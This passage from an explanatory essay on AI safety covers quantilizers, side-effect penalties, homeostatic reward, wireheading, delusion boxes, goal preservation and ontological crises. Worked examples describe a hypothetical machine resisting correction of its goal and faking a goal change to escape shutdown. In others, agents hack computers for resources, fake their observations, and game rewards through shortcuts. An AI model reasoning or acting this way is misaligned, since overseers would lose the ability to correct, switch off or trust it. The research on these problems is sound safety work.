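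Taylor also proved that no agent with this guarantee achieves higher expected utility than a quantilizer. An agent that can't raise any action's probability by more than a factor of $1/q$ does best by giving the action with the highest expected utility as much probability as the limit allows, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

The designer still has to choose $q$. Suppose the scores of ordinary actions are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and an action drawn from the trusted distribution again leads to disaster one time in 10,000.

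| $q$ | Average score of ordinary actions | Highest possible chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitate the person) | 50 | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 95 | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 99.5 | 1% |
| 0.001 | 99.95 | 10% |

The first step brings most of the benefit. Each later step adds very little and multiplies the possible risk by ten. At $q=0.0001$, the disaster could be certain. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that designers will be tempted to keep lowering $q$ because performance seems to improve until the agent fails, perhaps suddenly.

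A rough quantilizer is easy to build. The agent draws 100 actions from the trusted distribution and takes the one with the highest score. It can cause a disaster only if at least one of the 100 draws is disastrous, so the chance is again at most 1%.

### Does a quantilizer avoid the satisficer's problem?

MIRI argues that building a maximizer is often a good way to satisfice but not necessarily a good way to quantilize. If a person would build a maximizer in only one of a million decisions, a quantilizer with $q=0.01$ would build one in at most one of 10,000. The same kind of bound applies to its pursuit of resources. If the trusted people go right at the fork one time in 100, a quantilizer with $q=0.1$ goes right at most one time in ten, whatever its goal.

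This protection depends on the dangerous action being rare in the trusted distribution. Engineers write new software all the time, and an agent that imitates them may do the same. *Embedded Agency* points out that if a quantilizer builds other agents, it has no special reason to make them quantilizers too.

Repeated decisions weaken the guarantee. An agent that runs a 1% risk of disaster in each of 100 independent decisions has a 63% chance of at least one disaster, compared with just under 1% for the person it imitates. The guarantee weakens further when harm depends on a combination of choices. If a disaster requires ten particular moves in a row, and a person makes each one a tenth of the time, the person makes all ten with a probability of one in ten billion. An agent that quantilizes each move separately with $q=0.1$ could make them all with certainty.

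If the agent ranked complete ten-move plans with $q=0.1$, the chance of disaster would be at most one in a billion. But it would have to compare whole plans rather than single moves, and would give up much of the improvement it could get by choosing each move well. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to sequences of decisions and gives an efficient way to compute the agent's policy. It assumes that the harm from each decision doesn't depend on the others, which is untrue of the ten-move disaster.

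Equally large benefits can also offset large harms in the trusted distribution's average. Suppose half of a person's actions do 10 units of good and the other half do 10 units of harm, and the utility function omits both effects, which average zero. If the harmful half happens to score higher on the utility function, a quantilizer with $q=0.5$ chooses only from that half and does 10 units of harm every time. The bound above still holds, because the person's actions cause 5 units of harm on average and the quantilizer's cause 10, but it doesn't count the lost benefits.

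Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, found that quantilization gives the best guaranteed performance if the omitted effects can add only a limited amount to the score. If they can add any amount but subtract only a limited amount, either pure imitation or pure maximization has a better guarantee. If there is no limit in either direction, only imitation has any guarantee.

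Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, using 901, 3,835 and 380 human demonstrations. In each, the agent received a proxy objective that differed from the real task:

- A car between two hills had to reach a finish line, but its proxy rewarded it for being far to the right. The maximizer stayed on the right-hand hill.
- A one-legged robot had to hop forward, but its proxy rewarded it for leaning forward. The maximizer leaned and fell over.
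- A pinball player had to score points without trapping the ball, but its proxy counted only points. The maximizer trapped the ball between bumpers.

Quantilizers outperformed maximizers on the true task in all three cases. A quantilizer with $q=0.01$ also clearly beat plain imitation at hopping, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation at the other two tasks. Theoretical guarantees applied only to pinball, and the quantilizers only approximated the rule because they had to learn from limited samples. The results support the claim that quantilizing is safer than maximizing a bad proxy more strongly than the claim that it improves on copying people.

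### When the agent only has a copy of the person

Nobody can write down exactly how likely a person is to take each possible action, so an agent must learn an approximation. According to *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), relying on this approximation is a weakness of any method that keeps an agent close to an imitation of someone trusted, including penalties like the one Marklund and colleagues studied. An imitator that is unsure about the person assigns a small probability to actions the person would never take, and an agent looking for a high score can exploit those mistakes.

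The paper recommends a pessimistic imitator, which assigns each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible model of the person gives it.

| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work steadily | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Work fast | 0.3 | 0.4999 | 0.3 |
| Disable the alarm | 0 | 0.0001 | 0 |

An ordinary imitator that averages the models would disable the alarm one time in 20,000, while the pessimistic one never would. The pessimistic imitator's action probabilities add up to only 0.8, and it asks a person for help with the remaining probability of 0.2. The paper summarises the ordinary imitator's rule as "Don't do anything [that you know] I would never do" and the pessimistic one's as "Don't do anything I might never do". The drawback is that people must stay available to answer, and in very unfamiliar situations the agent may have to ask about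 almost everything.

### Charging the agent for side effects

A designer with no trusted person to imitate can subtract a penalty for changing the world. The difficulty is to measure change without listing everything that people care about. In 2018 Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability, which measures how many situations the agent has made harder to reach:

$$d(s,b)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x\in S}\max\big(R(b,x)-R(s,x),\,0\big).$$

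Here $s$ is the actual state, $b$ is a baseline state, and $S$ is the set of all states. $R(s,x)$ is close to 1 if the agent can reach state $x$ quickly from $s$, and 0 if it can't reach $x$ at all. The agent's reward falls by $\beta d$, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

For example, a robot can stand on the left or right of a room containing a vase that is either whole or broken, which gives four states. Ignoring travel time, the robot can reach all four while the vase is whole but only two after it breaks, so breaking the vase gives $d=1/2$. Walking across the room gives $d=0$, because the robot can walk back. If the route through the vase earns 10, the route around it earns 8, and the penalty is applied once, the robot goes around when $\beta$ is more than 4.

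The choice of baseline matters a great deal. If the baseline is the starting state, the robot has a reason to prevent changes that people make. In one of the team's gridworlds (small simulated worlds made of squares), a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person. A robot that uses the starting state as its baseline takes the sushi off the belt so that nobody eats it.

If the baseline is instead what would have happened if the robot had never acted, the robot may undo its good work. In another gridworld, the robot earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt. It collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken without the robot. To avoid both problems, the team compared each action with doing nothing at that step. Combined with relative reachability, this baseline removed the bad incentives in their experiments, while simpler combinations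 did not.

Relative reachability counts only losses, so an agent pays nothing for gaining new abilities. Attainable utility preservation, which Turner proposed with Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli in 2019, penalizes gains as well. The designer gives the agent some extra goals and subtracts a penalty for any change in how well the agent could achieve them:

$$R'(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i\big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

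$R$ is the reward for the main task and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. $Q_i(s,a)$ is how well the agent could achieve extra goal $i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. The table shows the penalty for three actions with two extra goals.

| Action | $Q_1$ | $Q_2$ | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Break the vase | 10 | 4 | $0.3\lambda$ |
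| Seize a power station | 16 | 16 | $0.6\lambda$ |

The power station is useful for both goals, so seizing it brings the largest penalty. The agent doesn't need to pursue the extra goals, and they don't need to match people's goals. In the 2019 gridworlds, agents behaved cautiously and still completed their tasks even when the extra goals were random. One of those worlds tested whether the agent would disable its off-switch.

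In 2020, Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Tadepalli applied the method to much larger, randomly generated worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. With a single random extra goal, the agent completed its task and avoided many side effects, though it performed modestly worse. The same year, Krakovna and colleagues proposed rewarding an agent for remaining able to do possible future tasks, measured against a baseline so that the agent would not interfere with other people.

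A fixed $\lambda$ works poorly for a goal without an upper limit. Suppose each extra goal gives a reward of at most 1 per step and the discount factor is 0.99, so no $Q_i$ can exceed 100. An agent that raises both from 10 to 100 in one action incurs a penalty of $9\lambda$, and the penalty can never be much larger however powerful the agent becomes. The machine that maximizes computation would accept that penalty to gain a galaxy. If it takes control in many small steps, the total penalty is only about $2.3\lambda$, because each step's gain is measured relative to an already higher starting point.

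Doing nothing is also a dangerous baseline for some jobs. A driver who does nothing at 100 kilometres an hour will crash, so a self-driving car needs a different baseline, such as pulling over safely. An agent might also build a helper that gathers resources for the main task without changing the agent's own ability to achieve the extra goals. The penalty would then miss most of the resources the helper gathers.

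### Balancing several needs

Another approach to moderation, homeostatic reward, imitates animals, which need some food and water but not as much as possible of either. It gives an agent several needs and rewards it for relieving them. Supporters see it as safer than an open-ended goal because it reduces the incentive for extreme actions. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested whether it also prevents an agent from exploiting its reward.

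Let $h_k$ be the strength of need $k$, from 0 for fully satisfied to 1. The agent's total drive $D$ and its reward at each step are

$$D(h)=\sum_k h_k^2,\qquad r_t=D(h_t)-D(h_{t+1}).$$

Squaring each need makes the agent attend to the most neglected one. If one need is at 0.9 and another at 0.3, lowering the first by 0.3 gives a reward of 0.45, while lowering the second by the same amount gives only 0.09.

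Adding up the rewards over an episode, one complete attempt at the task, cancels every drive except the first and last:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t=D(h_0)-D(h_T)\;\leq\;D(h_0).$$

The final drive can't be negative, so the agent's total relief can't exceed its starting drive. Metoyer gave each agent three needs, each starting at 0.5, which caps the total at 3 × 0.5², or 0.75. The cap also holds when the agent discounts later rewards, because if a need grows back, the agent loses reward for the growth before it can earn the same relief again.

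The cap limits what the agent would risk for more relief, as bounded utility functions do. But an agent that expects its needs to return still has reason to store supplies and protect them.

### Agents that relieved their needs and ignored the task

Metoyer used two gridworld puzzles. In DoorKey, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. In KeyCorridor, it has to find a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball within 270 steps. The agent earned a reward of up to 1 for solving the puzzle quickly, plus the homeostatic reward. Its needs were to see new views, pick things up and open doors, all of which help solve the puzzle.

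Some agents also had a shortcut, an action that set all three needs to zero without helping with the puzzle. Using it is a form of wireheading. Each agent was trained for two million steps with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. A run counted as a success if the agent solved at least 90% of its puzzles near the end of the run.

| Puzzle | Successful runs without the shortcut | Successful runs with it |
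|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 71 of 80 | 2 of 80 |
| KeyCorridor | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

In DoorKey, agents with the shortcut opened the door in only 14–17% of episodes, although they picked up the key in 73–92%. They kept their needs low and collected 93–96% of the capped reward, while most of their actions stayed close to random.

Metoyer calculated that, on 200 DoorKey layouts, an agent could earn at least 1.46 in total by using the shortcut once or twice and solving the puzzle. The trained agents earned only about 0.7. An agent that maximized this reward would therefore have solved the puzzle. The cap removed any good reason to abandon the task, but the learning algorithm failed to find the better behaviour.

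Metoyer suspects that even an agent acting at random collects most of the capped reward when the shortcut is available, since choosing evenly among seven actions would lead it to use the shortcut about 91 times in 640 steps. The frequent relief may then drown out the rare reward for reaching the goal. This explanation is untested, and the experiment covers only one algorithm and two small puzzles.

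Putting a price on the shortcut solved the problem in DoorKey. Each of these rows covers 20 runs in one version of the puzzle.

| Price per use | Successful runs | Share of steps using the shortcut | Typical episode length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6.1% | 635 steps |
| 0.01 | 3 | 4.3% | 627 steps |
| 0.1 | 20 | 1.0% | 35 steps |
| 1 | 20 | 0% | 22 steps |

A penalty of 0.1 was enough, even though a first use earned up to 0.75. Metoyer had predicted only three successes at that penalty. In a simplified version of the puzzle, a perfect agent stopped using the shortcut at a penalty of just over 0.011, because relief through the shortcut mostly replaced relief it could have got by solving the puzzle. This remedy requires the designer to know about the shortcut and detect its use. Agents can also exploit needs without a shortcut. When needs grew quickly in DoorKey, 18 of 20 runs ended with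 the agent repeatedly picking up and dropping the key, which relieved one need while the others went unmet.

### Deadlines and budgets

The most familiar way to limit a job is to set a deadline and a budget, and a designer can write both into the utility function. For the pi machine, the function could count only digits calculated before midnight and give a score of zero to any plan that uses more than ten kilowatt-hours of electricity. At the earlier estimate of about 5.4 billion digits per kilowatt-hour, the machine would calculate roughly 54 billion digits. It could exceed that only with a more efficient program or computer.

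A deadline stops the machine from planning for centuries, since anything it gains after the deadline is worth nothing to it. But a deadline does little to prevent the machine from gathering resources quickly. If the machine had two hours and spent the first breaking into 1,000 computers like its own, it would get 1,000 computer-hours of work from them in the second, instead of the two it would get from its own computer alone. A short deadline rules out building factories but may favour theft over purchase if theft is quicker.

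The machine also needs a reason to stop at midnight. Once it is certain that midnight has passed, nothing it does affects its utility, so it is indifferent between switching off and running for ever. If it thinks there is even a one-in-a-million chance that its clock is fast, it will go on calculating, for much the same reason that the paperclip machine went on checking. Subtracting a little utility for every hour it runs fixes this, provided the subtraction continues after midnight.

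Uncertainty causes a similar problem for budgets. A limit on average use allows a plan with a one-in-a-million chance of using ten million kilowatt-hours, because its average use is only ten. An absolute limit may exclude every plan, since no plan is certain to stay within it. The designer could limit the probability of exceeding the budget, but then the machine has no reason to keep the excess small when it does exceed it.

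It is harder to decide whose electricity use counts towards the budget. If the budget covers only electricity from the machine's own socket, the machine can send a program to somebody else's computer or persuade a company to do the calculation. If it covers all the electricity anyone uses as a result of the machine's actions, a single email could exceed it, because the people who read the email will go on using electricity for the rest of their lives. A workable budget has to include the machine's helpers, contractors and successors, but not everyone it has influenced. The designer has to decide whom to include before knowing what plans the machine will find.

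## Would the agent keep its utility function unchanged?

An electricity budget restrains a machine only while the budget is part of its utility function. A machine that can rewrite its own software could delete the budget or replace its whole utility function. Omohundro argued in 2008 that such a machine would almost always keep its goal, because the goal is more likely to be achieved if later versions of the machine still work towards it.

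The argument that an agent would keep its utility function depends on the agent judging any change by its current goal. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) gives the example of a machine that makes paperclips and considers switching to thumbtacks. Because it has not switched yet, it compares the two goals by how many paperclips each would lead to, and keeping its current goal usually leads to more.

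Suppose the pi machine has 1,000 days left and calculates 129 billion digits a day, the average pace of the 2013 record. It can keep its goal, switch to calculating digits of *e*, or adopt a utility function that gives every outcome the highest possible score.

| Goal it adopts | Score by its present goal | Score by the adopted goal |
|---|---|---|
| Digits of pi | 129 trillion | 129 trillion |
| Digits of *e* | 0 | 129 trillion |
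| Everything scores the maximum | Probably 0 | The maximum |

Only the middle column matters, because the machine still has its present goal when it decides. The machine would keep its electricity budget for the same reason. If it deleted the budget, it would use more electricity later, which would lower its utility under its present function.

The machine would protect its goal just as firmly if the goal were a mistake. If its engineers realised that they had meant *e* and tried to correct the goal, the machine would stand to lose 129 trillion digits of pi. If nothing quicker worked, it would spend 900 of its 1,000 days preventing the correction, because it could still compute 12.9 trillion digits in the other 100.

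### Is it irrational to drop a goal?

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, accept that keeping a goal usually helps an agent achieve it, but deny that rationality requires the agent to keep it. In their view, instrumental rationality only requires an agent to take suitable means to the goals it has. If the pi machine drops its goal today and calculates nothing tomorrow, it does not fail at any goal it has tomorrow. They argue only that a machine could change its goals without breaking a rule of instrumental rationality, and do not predict that machines will do so.

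A critic in the online discussion of the paper answers with the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button. The critic thinks she makes her mistake when she decides not to press it, because she still wants a blue wall then and needs to keep the goal to get one.

The critic is right about a maximizer with a fixed utility function. It gives the whole future one score, and a future without digits of pi scores zero, whatever the machine wants by then. The objection is stronger against the general claim that any intelligent agent will protect its goals. An agent could have a goal in a looser sense, as an intention it acts on while it has it, and intelligence alone may give it no reason to preserve that intention.

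### Three ways to judge a changed future

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when a self-modifying agent keeps its goal. Their example is an agent that plays chess by typing moves and receives a reward between 0 and 1 after each one. A bug in the program also lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether it uses the command depends on how it evaluates the future:

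- A hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then.
- An ignorant agent uses its present utility function but expects to go on choosing moves as it does now, whatever it does to its software.
- A realistic agent uses its present utility function and foresees how its altered self would behave.

Suppose ordinary chess gives an average reward of 0.5 per step, the discount factor is 0.99, and an agent that has used the command no longer gets any reward from chess. The agents then expect the following totals.

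| Agent | Value of keeping its utility function | Value of using the command |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 50 | 100 |
| Ignorant | 50 | 50 |
| Realistic | 50 | 0.5 |

The hedonistic agent uses the command. In the worst case, it then cares only about surviving to enjoy its perfect score, which could make it hard to stop. The ignorant agent is indifferent to using the command, so it may wreck its own software by accident. The realistic agent keeps its goal because it expects that using the command would earn it only the 0.5 from its current move, since its later self would have no reason to play well.

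Everitt and colleagues (2016) prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every later version of it will act as well as the original would have, judged by the original utility function. The agent may still rewrite its code to run faster, because that doesn't make its choices worse. The designer doesn't need to penalize self-modification, and a penalty could discourage such improvements. Hibbard's earlier proof, in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), assumed that the agent changes itself only for a definite gain. The 2016 theorem also covers agents that break ties arbitrarily.

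An intelligent agent therefore preserves its goal only if it both foresees the effects of changing itself and judges them by its present utility function. As Everitt and colleagues point out, such a realistic agent also creates problems for its designers, because it resists people who want to correct a badly written goal. If its designers meant it to learn its goal gradually, it may turn off the learning. It may also stop exploring if exploring lowers its expected utility, and so keep mistaken beliefs about the world.

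*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) sets out conditions for goals that an agent would let others update. One is that the possibility of an update through an official channel should never change which actions are best, so the agent would have no reason to block the channel. Any agents it builds would also need such goals, or it could avoid correction by handing its work to them.

### AIXI and the delusion box

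The 2016 theorem covers changes to the utility function but not to the information the agent feeds into it. A realistic chess agent whose utility is its reward could still alter the chess program to report a win after every move.

To study this problem, researchers have used variations on AIXI, an idealized agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined. AIXI treats every computer program as a hypothesis about its environment and gives shorter programs more weight. After a history $h$ of actions and observations, the total weight of the hypotheses that fit is

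$$\xi(h)=\sum_{q\ \text{consistent with}\ h}2^{-|q|},$$

where $|q|$ is the length of program $q$ in bits. A 10-bit program gets a weight of 1/1,024, and a 20-bit program about one in a million. When an observation contradicts a program, AIXI drops it. AIXI then works through its possible actions and their likely results, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer could carry out the full calculation, so AIXI is useful only for working out what an almost perfect learner would do.

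In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) gave four agents of this kind access to a "delusion box", which runs any program the agent supplies and can change the agent's observations before they reach it.

| What the agent seeks | How it earns utility | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | It observes a high reward | Yes, to show itself the maximum reward |
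| A goal | Its observations meet the goal, preferably soon | Yes, to fake those observations |
| Correct prediction | It predicts its next observation | Yes, to make its observations predictable |
| Knowledge | Its observations rule out many hypotheses | Not consistently |

The reward-seeker has to be fairly sure that the box exists before using it. If it expects an average reward of $\bar r$ without the box, it will use the box by the time its probability that the box exists passes $1/(2-\bar r)$, which is two thirds when $\bar r=0.5$. This requirement does little to stop the agent from using the box, since it can explore until it is almost certain that the box exists.

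The goal-seeker would use the box at a much lower probability, because its utility halves with every step it takes. If reaching the goal honestly takes ten steps and faking it takes one, a probability of 1 in 512 is enough. The knowledge-seeker gains little from the box, because it learns much less from a program it wrote itself than from observing the complicated world outside.

Using the box is a form of wireheading. Hibbard traces the name to a 1954 experiment in which rats neglected food to activate a wire connected to the pleasure centres of their brains. The agents in the table act consistently with their goals, though the word may suggest otherwise. Miller and colleagues argue that a machine that wireheads was maximizing the number in a register all along, and that people were wrong about its goal. Doing the task was only one way to raise that number.

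Like Omohundro's chess robot with its register, the pi machine would use the box if its utility were the total it reads on a counter. If its utility were the number of digits it actually calculates, it would not use the box, and a false total could even do harm by hiding a failed disk.

### What the agents do when they can lose their code

An agent that can't be altered risks nothing by deluding itself. Ring and Orseau therefore considered a second case, in which the environment can read and rewrite the agent's program. They compared the four agents with a survival agent, whose only goal is to keep its original code.

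In a simplified version, the only possible replacement for the reward-seeker's program is one that sets the box to give no reward. The reward-seeker then gets the maximum reward for as long as its code survives, so its best behaviour is the same as the survival agent's. It can still watch for danger, because the box can fake the reward while passing on everything else.

The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker have to replace their observations, which blinds them to threats. The goal-seeker may first seek safety by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating before using the box, or it may pursue its goal in the real world if that is safe enough. The prediction-seeker can look outside to protect itself, but what it sees will probably surprise it, and every surprise lowers its utility.

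The knowledge-seeker also protects its code, since it needs its intelligence to go on learning. But survival alone doesn't satisfy its goal, so it still investigates the world. Ring and Orseau conclude that the knowledge-seeker may be the best design for a generally intelligent machine. In his 2015 book, Hibbard objects that its goal is too specialised for most of the tasks people would give a machine, and that it is just as prone to harmful instrumental behaviour. For example, it could try to acquire a great deal of laboratory equipment to make more discoveries.

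Ring and Orseau argue for most of these results without fully proving them, and the case for the reward-seeker relies on a very simple environment. Still, they give a good reason to doubt that a deluded machine would be harmless, because it may still try to stop anyone from switching it off after it has arranged a perfect score for itself.

### Scoring a model of the world

Hibbard would fix this by defining utility over the agent's model of the world instead of its observations. He compares this with his concern for his dogs. He can't see them but believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he wants them to be well, not just to look well to him. He would therefore avoid anything that would mislead him about them.

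In Hibbard's scheme, the agent first learns a model $q$ from its history $h$ of actions and observations. It then works out what may be happening behind those observations and averages the utility of the possibilities:

$$u(h)=\sum_z P(z\mid h,q)\,u_q(h,z).$$

Here $z$ is a possible history of the model's internal states, $P(z\mid h,q)$ is its probability, and $u_q(h,z)$ is its utility. The history includes the agent's actions, so the agent knows when it has tampered with its own observations.

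In one of his examples, the agent can observe a switch that may change at random once every four steps. The agent earns 1 at each step if it correctly predicted the switch's position, and 0 otherwise. If it doesn't fake its observations, it is right on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the other, for an average of (3 + 0.5)/4, or 0.875. If it keeps faking them, it can only guess the switch's position, which earns an average of 0.5. The agent therefore has good reason not to fake its observations.

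Hibbard supports the idea with two examples, not a general proof. His argument also depends on the world continuing to surprise the agent. In a fully predictable world, an agent with an accurate model gains nothing from further observations, so it has no reason to protect them.

The designer also has to define the agent's values before the agent has learned its model of the world. Hibbard suggests writing a specification, such as "John Smith is healthy", which the agent later matches to something in its model. The specification may match nothing or the wrong thing. If the pi machine's model includes a flag that its checking program sets when a digit is correct, the machine might take "correct digits" to mean flags. Even with a perfectly accurate view of the world, it could then set flags without calculating anything.

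### When changing a goal helps to achieve it

Even an agent that sees the world accurately and judges changes by its present goal will sometimes choose to change that goal. In an example from Gallow, an agent wants only to press the left of two buttons as often as possible. Pressing the left button changes its goal to pressing the right one as often as possible, and pressing the right button changes it back. With ten presses, the agent can alternate and press the left button five times. If it insisted on keeping its present goal, it could never press the left button.

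This doesn't contradict the 2016 theorem, because the agent in Everitt and colleagues' model can combine any action in the world with any change to itself, or with no change. Gallow's agent can't press the left button without changing its goal.

A more practical exception arises when others can see the agent's goal. The theorem assumes that the agent's changes to itself can't affect what it observes, which is untrue if people inspect its code and treat it accordingly. Omohundro had already suggested that an agent might add a desire for revenge to its utility function to deter attackers. Miller and colleagues extend the idea to promises, bargaining and blackmail.

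Suppose the pi machine's engineers will switch it off with probability $p$ unless it spends half its time on work they want done. It could promise to do the work, but it would have no reason to keep the promise once the danger had passed. It could instead adopt a new utility function that makes it want to do the work. With 1,000 days left, it would then expect to compute 64.5 trillion digits of pi, compared with $129(1-p)$ trillion if it refuses, so it should change its goal if $p$ is above 0.5.

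The machine would do even better if it could fake the change and carry on as before. If the engineers would catch the machine with probability $c$ and switch it off, faking yields an expected $129(1-c)$ trillion digits. A real change is therefore the best plan only if both $p$ and $c$ are above 0.5, so the engineers need a reliable way to check the machine's actual goal. Miller and colleagues warn that a machine might really change its goal but hide a program that later changes it back.

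Changing its goal can also help an agent bargain. In one example, two agents must agree how to split $100 or both get nothing. An agent that changes its goal so that it would hate to accept less than $80 will probably get $80 from an ordinary opponent who knows this. But if both agents made this change, they would get nothing.

An agent can change its utility function several times, with each change worthwhile by its goals at the time, and still end up with a result that is very bad by its original goal. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer that form an alliance, and each adopts a goal that values both products equally. They then meet a powerful agent that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt the same preferences. By their new goals, the extra thumbtacks from cooperating outweigh the loss of every paperclip, so they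 agree, and the original paperclip maximizer ends up hating paperclips.

The paperclip maximizer could have guarded against this by refusing any later change that was a loss by the standard of its original goal. But its partner would then have had less reason to trust it, because the old goal would still have partly controlled changes to the new one.

How much an agent changes its utility function depends on its rivals. Miller and colleagues expect an agent far more powerful than all others to keep its goal, because it has no need to please them. At the other extreme, they imagine many equally advanced agents that compete for scarce resources and can't agree to limit the competition. Any agent that gave weight to its original goal would lose to rivals that gave less weight to theirs, so the survivors would devote almost their whole utility functions to influencing one another. This would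 require agents that can reliably see one another's goals but can't make a deal to protect them, which seems unlikely.

*Corrigibility Transformation* gives a test for whether a goal gives the agent a reason to change it. For any action that would change the goal, the designer caps the value of what follows at the value it would have had if the goal had stayed the same. If the cap changes which actions are best, the goal fails. At $p=0.8$, the expected number of digits is 64.5 trillion if the pi machine changes its goal and 25.8 trillion if it keeps it. The cap lowers the first figure to 25.8 trillion, so changing the goal is no longer better than keeping it, and the goal fails the test.

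### What if the agent's concepts change?

An agent can keep its utility function unchanged and still become unable to apply it when its model of the world changes. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that has learned classical physics and has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its goal defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, its new model may contain no clearly defined atoms, so the goal would no longer assign a score to anything in the model.

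De Blanc suggests translating the old utility function into the new concepts. In his example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then discovers that there are five cells. His program looks for the translation between the two models that lets each predict the other's results as accurately as possible. The utility of new cell $j$ is then

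$$U_{\text{new}}(j)=\sum_i \phi_{ij}\,U_{\text{old}}(i),$$

where $\phi_{ij}$ is the probability that new cell $j$ corresponds to old cell $i$. The table shows the result for de Blanc's goal and for a different one, standing in the second cell from the left.

| Original goal | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand at the right-hand end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
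| Stand in the second cell from the left | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

De Blanc's agent still knows where to go if its goal is the right-hand end of the corridor, because the corridor still has a right-hand end. A goal of reaching one particular cell of the two old middle cells is less clear. The new middle cell is about equally likely to correspond to either of them, so standing there counts as half a success, even though nobody chose that value.

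De Blanc acknowledges that the method is only a beginning. It works for a small class of models and would take too much computation for large ones. His program found several different solutions, and he reports the best of ten runs. A machine that used another solution might behave differently.

AIXI's utility function keeps its meaning when its theories change, because it values only a reward in its observations, and those keep the same form. But for the same reason, AIXI would have a reason to use a delusion box, which would let it alter its own observations. Hibbard's agents value things in a model that they keep revising, so the meaning of their utility function can change. For example, the words "John Smith is healthy" can stay the same while the agent revises its view of what they refer to.

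The machine that maximizes computation could face this problem too. Suppose its designers thought of an operation as the flip of a switch, and the machine later adopts a physics that has no switches, only systems that change state. If it translates "operation" as any change of state, the rocks around it already perform an enormous number of operations, and it may see little need to build computers. If it counts only changes that somebody can control and use, it has reason to turn the rocks into computers. Its old utility function doesn't determine which translation to use, because it gives no score to states described in the new terms.

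A utility function can therefore stay fixed through a change of concepts only if the rule for translating it is also fixed. De Blanc suggests that, before switching the agent on, programmers could define utility in one model they understand and use the rule to extend it to every other model. If they leave the choice to the machine, they may not be able to correct it afterwards. Once the machine decides that any change of state counts as an operation, that definition becomes part of its goal, and it has the same reason to resist correction as the pi machine has to resist a switch to *e*.

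## Do real AI systems behave like agents with a fixed utility function?

We assumed that every machine in the examples so far has a fixed utility function. Developers don't write such a function into a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They train it to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents, then train it further to give answers that people or automatic tests rate highly. Some researchers have argued that a sufficiently advanced system would act as if it were maximizing a utility function anyway, because choosing in any other way would make it lose things it values.

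### The coherence argument

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) rejects the "coherence argument". According to this argument, an agent whose choices fit no utility function can end up with a result that is worse, by its own standards, than another it could have had. Advanced AI systems will supposedly avoid such mistakes, so their choices will fit a utility function. People who accept this often go on to predict that such systems will seek resources and resist changes to their goals.

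*Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) gives an example of the kind of mistake involved. An agent prefers bananas to apples, carrots to bananas, and apples to carrots. It pays a penny to swap its apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. It then has an apple again, but is three pence poorer. A hundred rounds would cost it £3. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump. The agent can escape by dropping one of its three preferences. For example, if it no longer prefers apples to carrots, it stops trading when it gets the carrot.

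### Agents with incomplete preferences

The fruit trader breaks the axiom of transitivity, but Thornley's main objection concerns completeness, the axiom that an agent either prefers one of two options or is indifferent between them. An agent could instead have a "preferential gap", where it neither prefers one option nor regards the two as equally good. Adding a small bonus to one option is a way to tell a gap from indifference. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will choose whichever pot gets an extra dollar, but someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when the egg comes with a dollar.

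A money pump might work on this second person too. Suppose they own the egg and a dollar. A trader offers to swap both for the album, and then to swap the album for the egg alone. They have no preference against either swap, so they might accept both and lose the dollar.

But their preferences don't make them accept the second offer. Thornley suggests that such an agent should never choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. An agent that had turned down the egg with the dollar would then refuse the egg alone and keep the album. Thornley argues that this rule blocks every money pump for completeness. The rule also never makes the agent choose against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers and its own later choices.

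The theorems cited for the coherence argument do not close this gap. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem concerns which preferences fit a utility function and has nothing to do with losses from trading. The complete class theorem does concern avoidable losses, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson published arguments for all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms in 2022, but his arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness.

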